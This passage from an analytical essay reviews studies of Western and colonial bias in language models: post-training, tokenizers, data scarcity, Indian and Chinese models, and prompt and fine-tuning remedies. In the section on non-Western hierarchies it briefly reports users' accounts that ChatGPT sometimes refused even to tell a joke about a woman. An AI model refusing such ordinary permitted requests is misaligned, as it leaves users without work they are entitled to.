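| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Every model they tested was closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before post-training, and the reverse was true afterward. Comparisons with Germany and Australia changed little. These shifts are small, and Khan and colleagues found that survey answers are sensitive to format. Still, the pretraining text alone can't explain a change in which country a model resembles more, because that text was the same before and after post-training.

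Post-training data can also reduce inequality. Tülu 2, one of the Llama-based models, was fine-tuned on data that was meant to be English but was 13.1% other languages. Its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Another model, Zephyr, was fine-tuned on data that was 99.9% English, and its ability to find answers in a passage got worse in six of the nine. On that task, all four finished chat models got worse in Bengali, which had 71 of the roughly 1.3 million examples in Tülu's set and none in Zephyr's.

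Ryan and colleagues also tested a reward model, a program that scores answers during preference training, with Reddit questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. It ranked the United States above 179 of 180 other countries (Morocco seems to have been the exception), and its rankings correlated at 0.93 with those of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling, the chat model trained with it, didn't end up with this ranking and still rated countries much as the other Mistral models did.

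The likely reason is that preference training changes the behavior its examples cover and leaves the rest as it was after pretraining. If few of the examples compared countries, the reward model's national bias had little chance to affect the trained model. This would also explain how post-training can change a model's answers to some questions but barely change its stereotypes.

### A preference for younger applicants

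A hiring experiment gives the clearest case of a bias that grew after pretraining. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten developers, each before and after post-training. The models read a job advertisement and two invented career profiles, then chose one person to interview. The researchers varied the name on one profile to suggest race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest age. Each model made 121,600 choices, with the profiles shown in both orders.

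After post-training, the callback rate for older applicants fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to the rate for younger ones. This relative rate fell in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 had no age preference before post-training but penalized older applicants by 10 points afterward.

Post-training seems to have removed one bias from these models while adding or strengthening another. Gemma 3's penalty for Black applicants fell from 7.1 points before post-training to 0.2 afterwards, and Granite's similar penalty disappeared. Post-training also made the models give more weight to qualifications, so it could have simply made them more decisive and strengthened every preference they already had, but the drop in the race penalties counts against this explanation.

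The researchers could compare the stages of post-training only for Olmo, whose developer publishes the intermediate versions. Olmo's age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains the model on example answers. They call this stage the most likely source of the bias in the other models too, which is a reasonable guess based on one model family.

Bone and colleagues' study of age discrimination shows that models can come to share a bias after pretraining. Before post-training, at least nine of the ten models leaned against the same applicant in 5.6% of cases, and afterwards in 17.3%. Developers often use the same public sets of example answers, which could make their models more alike. The study didn't examine colonial hierarchies, but it matters for how to read audits that find one. When models from several companies all rank the same countries low, the bias could come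 from the web text they have in common or from later training, so their agreement alone doesn't identify the cause.

### Tokens, safety rules and defaults

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is one cause outside both the pretraining text and the example answers. A common method starts with single characters and keeps merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words end up as single tokens, while Arabic words stay split into several.

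*The Algorithmic Unconscious* (Boisnard, 2026) counted tokens in sentences with the same meaning, a fairer comparison than Fukui's count per character. Arabic needed 1.6 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's tokenizer and nearly four times as many with Mistral's. The set of sentences was small, so the ratios may not hold for other texts. Companies usually charge by the token and limit how many fit in a prompt. At a ratio of four, an Arabic speaker would pay four times as much for the same text and could fit only a quarter as much text in a prompt.

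The Arabic text was the same each time, so the difference between 1.6 and 4 comes from an engineering decision, although that decision includes choosing which sample of text to build the tokenizer from.

Splitting words can also hide their meaning. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reports a Quechua linguist's account that the usual tokenizers cut such words in the wrong places, and that one designed around Quechua grammar did significantly better in later tasks. This is one practitioner's report, without figures, but it is plausible because Quechua has long, regular words and little text from which a model could learn to recombine the pieces.

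Safety tuning applies someone's idea of what is harmful. Boisnard argues that this idea is mostly North American, but does not measure its effects. A Swahili researcher interviewed by Shahid and colleagues said that Google's tool for detecting toxic language misjudged "dawg", which is friendly in America but disrespectful in Kenya, and "fat", which can be a compliment in parts of Africa. If a developer used such a tool to choose training examples, the model would learn American norms even if the examples came from Kenyan conversations.

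Product defaults are another cause. A company decides whether to give the model the user's country, how many answers to show, and whether to serve a compressed version to people who don't pay. Veselovsky and colleagues found that a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" greatly increased the share of local answers. A product that added this sentence automatically would therefore give Turkish users different answers from one that didn't, even with the same training data and model. PULSE also had a default of this kind, because it returned one face when a great many would have fitted.

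### Why the text is missing

Data scarcity itself has causes, including recent decisions by companies. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, most of whom worked on detecting harmful posts. Quechua has about 8 million speakers and the other three have at least 80 million each, so many people write in these languages.

Much of that writing is on social media, and the companies that own the platforms have restricted outside access to it. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders study public posts. TikTok limited its research access to the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said firms had become wary of sharing data after ChatGPT came out, because they wanted it for their own models. A researcher in Tanzania couldn't get the posts needed to study how hate speech in Kenyan elections had changed between 2007 and 2022.

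The specialists said that where data are scarce, companies use machine translation, old dictionaries, Bible translations and colonial-era texts because they are cheap. When Quechua linguists offered to help build something better, Google reportedly proposed that they do it as volunteers. One company assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Engineers in Kenya and Tanzania had trouble buying the chips to train their own models.

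Shahid and colleagues trace all this to the colonial suppression of local languages. The link is direct for Quechua and its church texts, but commercial incentives explain much of the rest. A former Meta employee said the safety team put the United States first because most of the revenue came from Western markets. A company with no colonial past would have the same incentive. The two explanations are compatible, since colonial rule helped make some of these markets poor. Interviews can't measure how much each contributes, and most of the 22 interviewees had no inside knowledge of a large platform's budget. But the interviews do show that a lack of data can be the result of a decision as well as the reason for one.

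### A gap that needs two causes

Better experiments could sometimes divide the blame for a gap between the data and the design. If unequal data always added 14 points to the gap and a design choice always added 6, the data would account for 70% of it and the design for 30%. But in many of the cases above, the contributions aren't fixed like this, as an invented example illustrates.

People in two regions, North and South, use different names for the same 100 foods. A user in either region asks an assistant what each food is called and counts only the local name as right. The developer decides whether the training text covers the regions equally or is mostly Northern, and whether the assistant uses the name that fits the user's location or the one that appears more often in the text.

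Assume that even the mostly Northern text contains every Southern name often enough for the model to learn it. When the text is split equally between the two regions, the Northern name is more frequent for 50 of the foods and the Southern name for 50. When most of the text is Northern, the Northern name is more frequent for 90.

| Rule for answering | Equal text | Unequal text |
|---|---|---|
| Use the user's location | North 100, South 100: **gap 0** | North 100, South 100: **gap 0** |
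| Use the more frequent name | North 50, South 50: **gap 0** | North 90, South 10: **gap 80** |

The gap appears in only one of the four cells, so how much of it we attribute to the text depends on whether the text or the rule changes first. Starting from the top left cell, changing the text alone produces no gap. Changing the rule as well raises the gap to 80 points, so the rule looks like the whole cause. If the rule changes first, there is no gap until the text becomes unequal, and the text looks like the whole cause instead. Neither order is more correct than the other.

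Statisticians would call this an interaction. Its size is what remains after subtracting the effects that each change has alone:

$$80 - 0 - 0 = 80$$

so here the interaction is everything. One could average the two orders and announce that text and rule are each responsible for 40 points, and there are respectable formulas that do this. But the 50–50 split comes from the decision to average. Correcting the text alone would remove 80 points, and so would correcting the rule alone.

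The evidence suggests something close to this for real models. In the MEMOED study, the model answered "jeans" instead of naming particular garments because generic words were common in the training text and its answers favoured common words. Compressing a model worsens its performance on groups that are rare in the data. Fine-tuning may have created the dialect gap by teaching a game to a model that had learned more about some dialects than others.

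The answer also depends on which alternatives a study compares. Among models trained on 25 similar English data recipes, differences in the data explained little of the difference between models, even though all of them had learned their stereotypes from data. If the comparison had included collections from Senegal or Peru, the share due to data would probably have been much larger. A percentage from one study therefore doesn't apply to a different set of models.

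### Choosing the text is a design decision

Another problem with the division into data and design came up in the 2020 argument. LeCun suggested that the most efficient way to fix biased data was to show the network every category equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn rightly replied that this was "also an algorithmic choice". Somebody had decided to use a collection of mostly white faces, and using a different collection would also have been a decision.

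"Unbiased" data need the same kind of decision. A photo collection that matched the British population would be mostly white, as The Verge points out, and a system trained on it would probably work better on white faces. A collection with equal numbers from every group would misrepresent Britain but might serve its people more evenly. Developers have to choose between the two, however carefully they gather the pictures. Developers of language models likewise choose the crawl, the filter, the weight of each language and the example answers. Tülu's developers accidentally left in other languages, which made up 13.1% of the data, and the model benefited.

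Developers can only choose from text that exists, though, and the amount varies greatly by subject. A company that wants less stereotyped English can select from trillions of words. A company that wants a model to know Quechua farming terms may find a Bible, a colonial dictionary and a few websites. It could pay people to write or record more, but it couldn't recover what past generations never had the chance to write down. In such cases the historical record limits what any developer can do at a reasonable cost, so the mirror view is closer to right for Quechua than for English.

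## Do local data, local developers or new instructions remove the bias?

If a bias comes from a shortage of local text, adding more should reduce it. If it comes from the decisions of American companies, a model built in Bengaluru or Beijing should have less of it. Developers in many countries have now built models for their own regions, and each model is a rough test of these explanations.

### Indian models on Western foundations

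*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for India with six general ones, including GPT-4o. Its first test used ten questions from the World Values Survey, a poll covering about 120 countries. The answers to these questions place each country on a two-dimensional map of values. When the prompt didn't mention India, every Indian model was further from India on this map than the United States was.

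They also picked 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and scored each model's lean:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{S(\text{model, India}) - S(\text{model, US})}{1 - S(\text{India, US})}$$

Here $S$ is the similarity between two sets of answers, from 0 to 1. The lean ranges from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, scored about −0.22, and no model leaned significantly towards India.

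A model can lean towards America without answering as Americans do. When asked about military rule, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans called it a good way to govern. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", an answer that only 63% of Americans gave.

Four of the Indian models have a known Western relative, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about customs.

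| Western model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → AryaBhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

There were only 46 questions about India, so each is worth about two points, and AryaBhatta's gain and Sarvam-M's loss are both tiny. On a separate etiquette test, Sarvam-M's accuracy on Indian situations was 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while the related Mistral model scored 61%.

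Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training can make a model lose some of what it knew. But they compared the Indian models with the chat versions of the Western models, while the Indian developers often started from versions without chat training. Some of the losses may therefore come from less skilful post-training.

The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra also machine-translated English example answers into Hindi, so these data contained little that was specific to India. A translated explanation of how to write a cover letter teaches a model Hindi but nothing about India. These models are good evidence that a local developer and a local language aren't enough to remove the bias, but weak evidence about whether a large amount of text written by Indians would.

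Krutrim-2 is more informative because an Indian company seems to have trained it from scratch. It still leaned American. China offers a larger test, since its leading companies pretrain their own models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires on morals and values. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the models to answer as a Chinese person, helped only slightly.

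### Arabic text about the West

One explanation is that text in a language is often not about the places where people speak it. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, took Arabic posts from Twitter and blanked out one item in each, such as a dish, a drink or a name. In 250 of the 628 resulting prompts, the rest of the post made clear that the item should be Arab. The researchers paired every Western item with every Arab one and checked which the model gave a higher probability. If the model took the context into account, the Western item would score higher almost 0% of the time.

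The models, all trained to handle Arabic, mostly scored between 40% and 60%. A model with no preference would score 50%, although Naous and colleagues call these results a preference for Western items. More likely, the models hardly used the context, since their scores were about the same on prompts that gave no cultural hint. Putting a few Arab examples before the prompt lowered most scores, while adding the label "[Arab]" did little.

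Models trained only on Arabic had the same problem, though less severely than most multilingual ones. To find out why, researchers took six collections of Arabic text and trained a simple model on each that only counts which words follow which. These models had no post-training or safety rules, so any difference between them had to come from the text. Arabic Wikipedia produced the most Western score, followed by international news and the general web. Local news and tweets produced the least Western scores.

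This is some of the clearest evidence that text causes the bias, and it shows why "more Arabic data" is too vague a remedy. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and part of the Arabic web is probably machine-translated from English. A developer who filtered Arabic pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, as developers often do in other languages, could make the dataset more Western while trying to improve it.

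Improving a model's skill in a language doesn't reliably reduce the bias either. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm and colleagues (2025) compared answers from successive Google Gemma and OpenAI models with World Values Survey responses. As the models got better at Portuguese, their answers also moved closer to those of Portuguese speakers, but this pattern didn't hold consistently in other languages.

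### Where the developer's country does matter

Other comparisons find clear national differences. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) scored GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, on two standard dimensions of culture. On individualism, GPT-4 scored 1.21 and ERNIE scored −0.89, a collectivist result. On acceptance of unequal power, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE scored 0.76. Each model was close to the norms of its home country.

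The paper attributes the result to training data, but the two models come from different companies and differ in almost everything else too, including their post-training and the laws their makers must follow. The result also conflicts with that of Haslett and colleagues, who used twenty models, so their outcome is less likely to be due to a single unusual product.

The developer's country has a clearer effect on political bias. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on disputes between the United States and China. Every Chinese model favoured China overall. The American models ranged from slightly pro-China to moderately pro-American, and France's Mistral was almost neutral.

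In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six world leaders and several countries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin higher than the Western models did. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the places listed. Mistral, the French model, did not particularly favor Macron. These results don't fit a simple rule that models favor their own country.

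Both text and rules probably contribute. DeepSeek rated Xi higher in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in English. GPT-4o's ratings also moved with the language in a broadly similar way, and no Chinese regulator controls GPT-4o, so text is the likelier cause of that shift. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, likewise found that GPT gave more group-minded answers in Chinese than in English, and they found the same pattern in ERNIE. (Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute how robust this is.)

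The evidence for rules is more direct. DeepSeek's working notes before it rated Xi included a reminder to avoid "commentary on domestic policies". ABC 17 News reported that China's 2023 regulations require chatbots to follow "core socialist values". A plausible account is that English-heavy pretraining gives most models broadly similar values, and that developers then adjust the answers on subjects their government or customers care about. That would explain why Chinese models give American-like answers to a morals questionnaire but follow the Chinese position on Taiwan.

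### Hierarchies that are not Western

A remedy that makes a model less American can leave it with a different hierarchy. Chinese users complained that ERNIE told them a woman's "value" falls as she ages and that she should marry young, according to *Public Perceptions of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2023). Many blamed patriarchal Chinese culture. ChatGPT was less explicitly biased and sometimes refused even to tell a joke about a woman. These are users' reports, so they can't show how often either model responded in these ways.

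DeepSeek's notes also listed Xinjiang among the topics to avoid. A model that won't discuss Xinjiang can't pass on what Uyghurs say happened to them there, which protects the government in Beijing. By Shahid's measure, Falcon, the small model from Abu Dhabi, wrote about the Middle East in a more Orientalist way than GPT-4 did, so having a local developer doesn't guarantee less bias.

The same problem arises within a country. An Indian model that perfectly matched the average Indian's views could still treat the knowledge of Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the Hindu order, as superstition, because most survey respondents aren't Dalits. An audit that measured only distance from American opinion would give that model an excellent score.

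### Teaching a model to answer like Americans

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to correct models with survey data. They asked three small models from the United States, Poland and China how important God is, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models had to answer as 63 kinds of people, such as a Slovak woman over 65 with a degree. (The survey had no recent Polish data, so Slovakia stood in for Poland.) The error for each group was

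$$W = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9} \left|F_{\text{people}}(k) - F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at $k$ or below. If everybody in a group said 4 and the model always said 7, the error would be 3/9, or 0.33.

No model did best on its home population. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B had its largest error, 0.436, on Chinese people. It usually answered 7 or 8 on their behalf, while 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1.

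The researchers then took Poland's Bielik and the five groups it got most wrong, all of them American. They trained a small add-on to the model with 1,180 survey answers from those groups, on subjects other than religion. This took less than 14 minutes. The error on the God question fell by 16.8% on average for the five groups, but it rose by 50.2% for the Chinese ones. The paper's averages imply these errors by country:

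| People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Slovak | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| American | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Bielik's error on Chinese people rose by 50.2%, but from a small base. The errors for the three countries ended up closer together. But the average error over all 63 groups rose slightly, from about 0.23 to 0.24, and the five groups with the largest errors were now all Chinese and mostly elderly.

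Bielik seems to have learned to give higher numbers for every group. This moved its answers closer to those of religious Americans and Slovaks and further from those of secular Chinese people. Qwen's answers also rose after training on the five groups it predicted worst, all Chinese, although those groups' actual answers were low. Its error on them grew by 13.9%, which could be chance, while its error on Americans fell by 13.5%.

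With only one test question, nobody can tell whether Bielik learned something about Americans or just learned to prefer high numbers. A question on which Americans give lower numbers than Chinese people would distinguish the two explanations.

### Searching for a better prompt

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources and leaves the model unchanged. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) places five open models on the same map of values that Agarwal and colleagues used. When the prompt named no country, all five clustered in one Western-leaning area. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name cut the average distance between the models' positions and the countries' real positions by 29% to 56%.

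Software then searched for better wording. One model proposed instructions, and the software tested each on some of the countries and kept whichever brought the answers closest to the survey. On countries left out of the search, the best method beat the handwritten sentence for four of the five models. Llama 4's distance from the survey answers fell from 2.82 with no country named to 2.01 with the handwritten sentence and 0.82 with the optimized one. For Llama 3.3, the handwritten sentence remained best.

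As with the pumpkins and the gift-giving customs, much of the measured gap comes from the models' defaults rather than from missing knowledge. But naming the country in the prompt doesn't reliably correct those defaults. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, it moved the general models only about 20% closer to India, and the Indian models only 6%.

### What a survey score leaves out

A model can match a country's position on the map and still get its survey answers wrong, because the map reduces ten answers to two coordinates and errors can cancel out. For example, overstating how religious Jordanians are could offset understating their national pride. Eren and colleagues also warn that a shorter distance on the map needn't mean appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing.

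Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short pieces on subjects such as a favourite food or festival, most of them with a model suggesting words as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose to write about India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue, which is an American custom for the Fourth of July.

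The researchers then told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user, and all its first suggestions became Indian. The descriptions around them hardly changed. The model still wrote about "spices that tell a story", like a brochure for tourists, so the instruction had corrected the content and left the framing alone. (Essays on favourite foods invite such prose everywhere. Seeing what the model suggests to Americans who write about pizza would show how much of this is exoticism.)

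Whom a model credits is even further from what a survey measures. A model's answers about God or military rule don't affect whether it mentions Jagadish Chandra Bose when someone asks who invented the radio. A model can match a population's opinions perfectly and still cite only foreigners as experts on that population. Fixing this would require training examples that credit the right people and a test that counts how often the model names them.

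### Varshney's three kinds of openness

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, thinks the problem starts with who decides what good behaviour is. His paper *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) is about alignment, the work of making a model behave according to chosen values. He considers it colonial for a powerful company to treat its own Western ethics as universally correct and leave no room for others, which he calls moral absolutism. He compares companies with closed models to metropoles, the ruling centres of empires, because everyone else has to live with the values these companies put in.

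He proposes three kinds of openness:

- *Openness of models* means that other developers can download a model and retrain it. Jacaranda Health, for example, took Meta's Llama 2, trained it further on 322 million tokens of Swahili, and is using it to develop a maternal-health service in East Africa.
- *Openness to society* means that the communities an application affects help decide how it should behave.
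- *Openness to excluded knowledges* means admitting ways of knowing that colonial rule suppressed, including ones that people pass on through music, images or ceremony.

His model for this is Hinduism, which has no single founder, book or dogma. Its scriptures contradict one another, and some of the schools that grew up around them reject the oldest, the Vedas, altogether. He borrows *viśeṣa-dharma*, right conduct that depends on the particular situation, and sketches a technical design for models whose values vary with where people use them.

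The Indian models are an unplanned test of the first kind of openness. Their developers could download and retrain Llama, Gemma and Mistral, as Varshney recommends, but the resulting models still didn't reflect Indian values. The developers were free to change the models, but they also needed text written by Indians and the money to use it. This result doesn't count against the other two kinds of openness, which nobody has tested in this way.

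### Does this make every value equally good?

Varshney's proposal could be criticized as relativist. If a model should reflect local values, an Indian model should presumably say more often that military rule is a good idea, and a Chinese one might tell women that they lose value with age. Eren and colleagues cite research finding that models less like Western populations were more likely to produce answers that conflict with human rights. Hindu tradition can also conflict with human rights, since many of its texts made a person's particular duties depend on caste.

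One reply is that a model can report a view without endorsing it. It can say that 53% of Indians in a survey approved of military rule, and explain why they did, without recommending it. Another is that the tradition Varshney draws on consists largely of argument. Its schools tried to refute each other, which would make little sense if they had thought all views were equally good. Hindu ethics also recognizes duties that bind everyone, such as not harming others.

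These replies work well when a user wants an explanation, but less well when the model has to act, for instance when a father asks for help arranging his fourteen-year-old daughter's marriage. Somebody has to decide in advance what the model will do, and "it depends on the community" doesn't settle whether the father or the daughter speaks for that community. A developer can reasonably set a short list of limits for everyone and leave the rest open. This leaves plenty of room for moral variety, so it avoids Varshney's complaint about companies that leave none.

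### Who benefits when knowledge is open?

The second objection is that openness makes extraction easier. If a community publishes its medical knowledge so that models will include it, companies can also use that knowledge in products without paying for it. Zhang and Lu add in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* that well-meant attempts to include "diverse values" can reduce a group's changing social life to a fixed profile and to data for others to take. They would give more say to the people most exposed to harm from AI, such as content moderators, whatever their culture, but they don't explain how a developer would do this.

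Opening a model and opening an archive are separate decisions. A company can publish its model's weights while a community keeps control of its recordings, as Te Hiku Media did with its licence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for India, in which local universities and civic groups would keep collections of text and decide who may use them and on what terms.

The technique used on Bielik makes this practical because the add-on is a separate, fairly small file. A community could download an open model, train the add-on with its own material, and keep both on its own computers. With a closed model, it would normally have to send the material to the company first. The community would still need engineers and a server. If it published the add-on, it could no longer control who learned from it.
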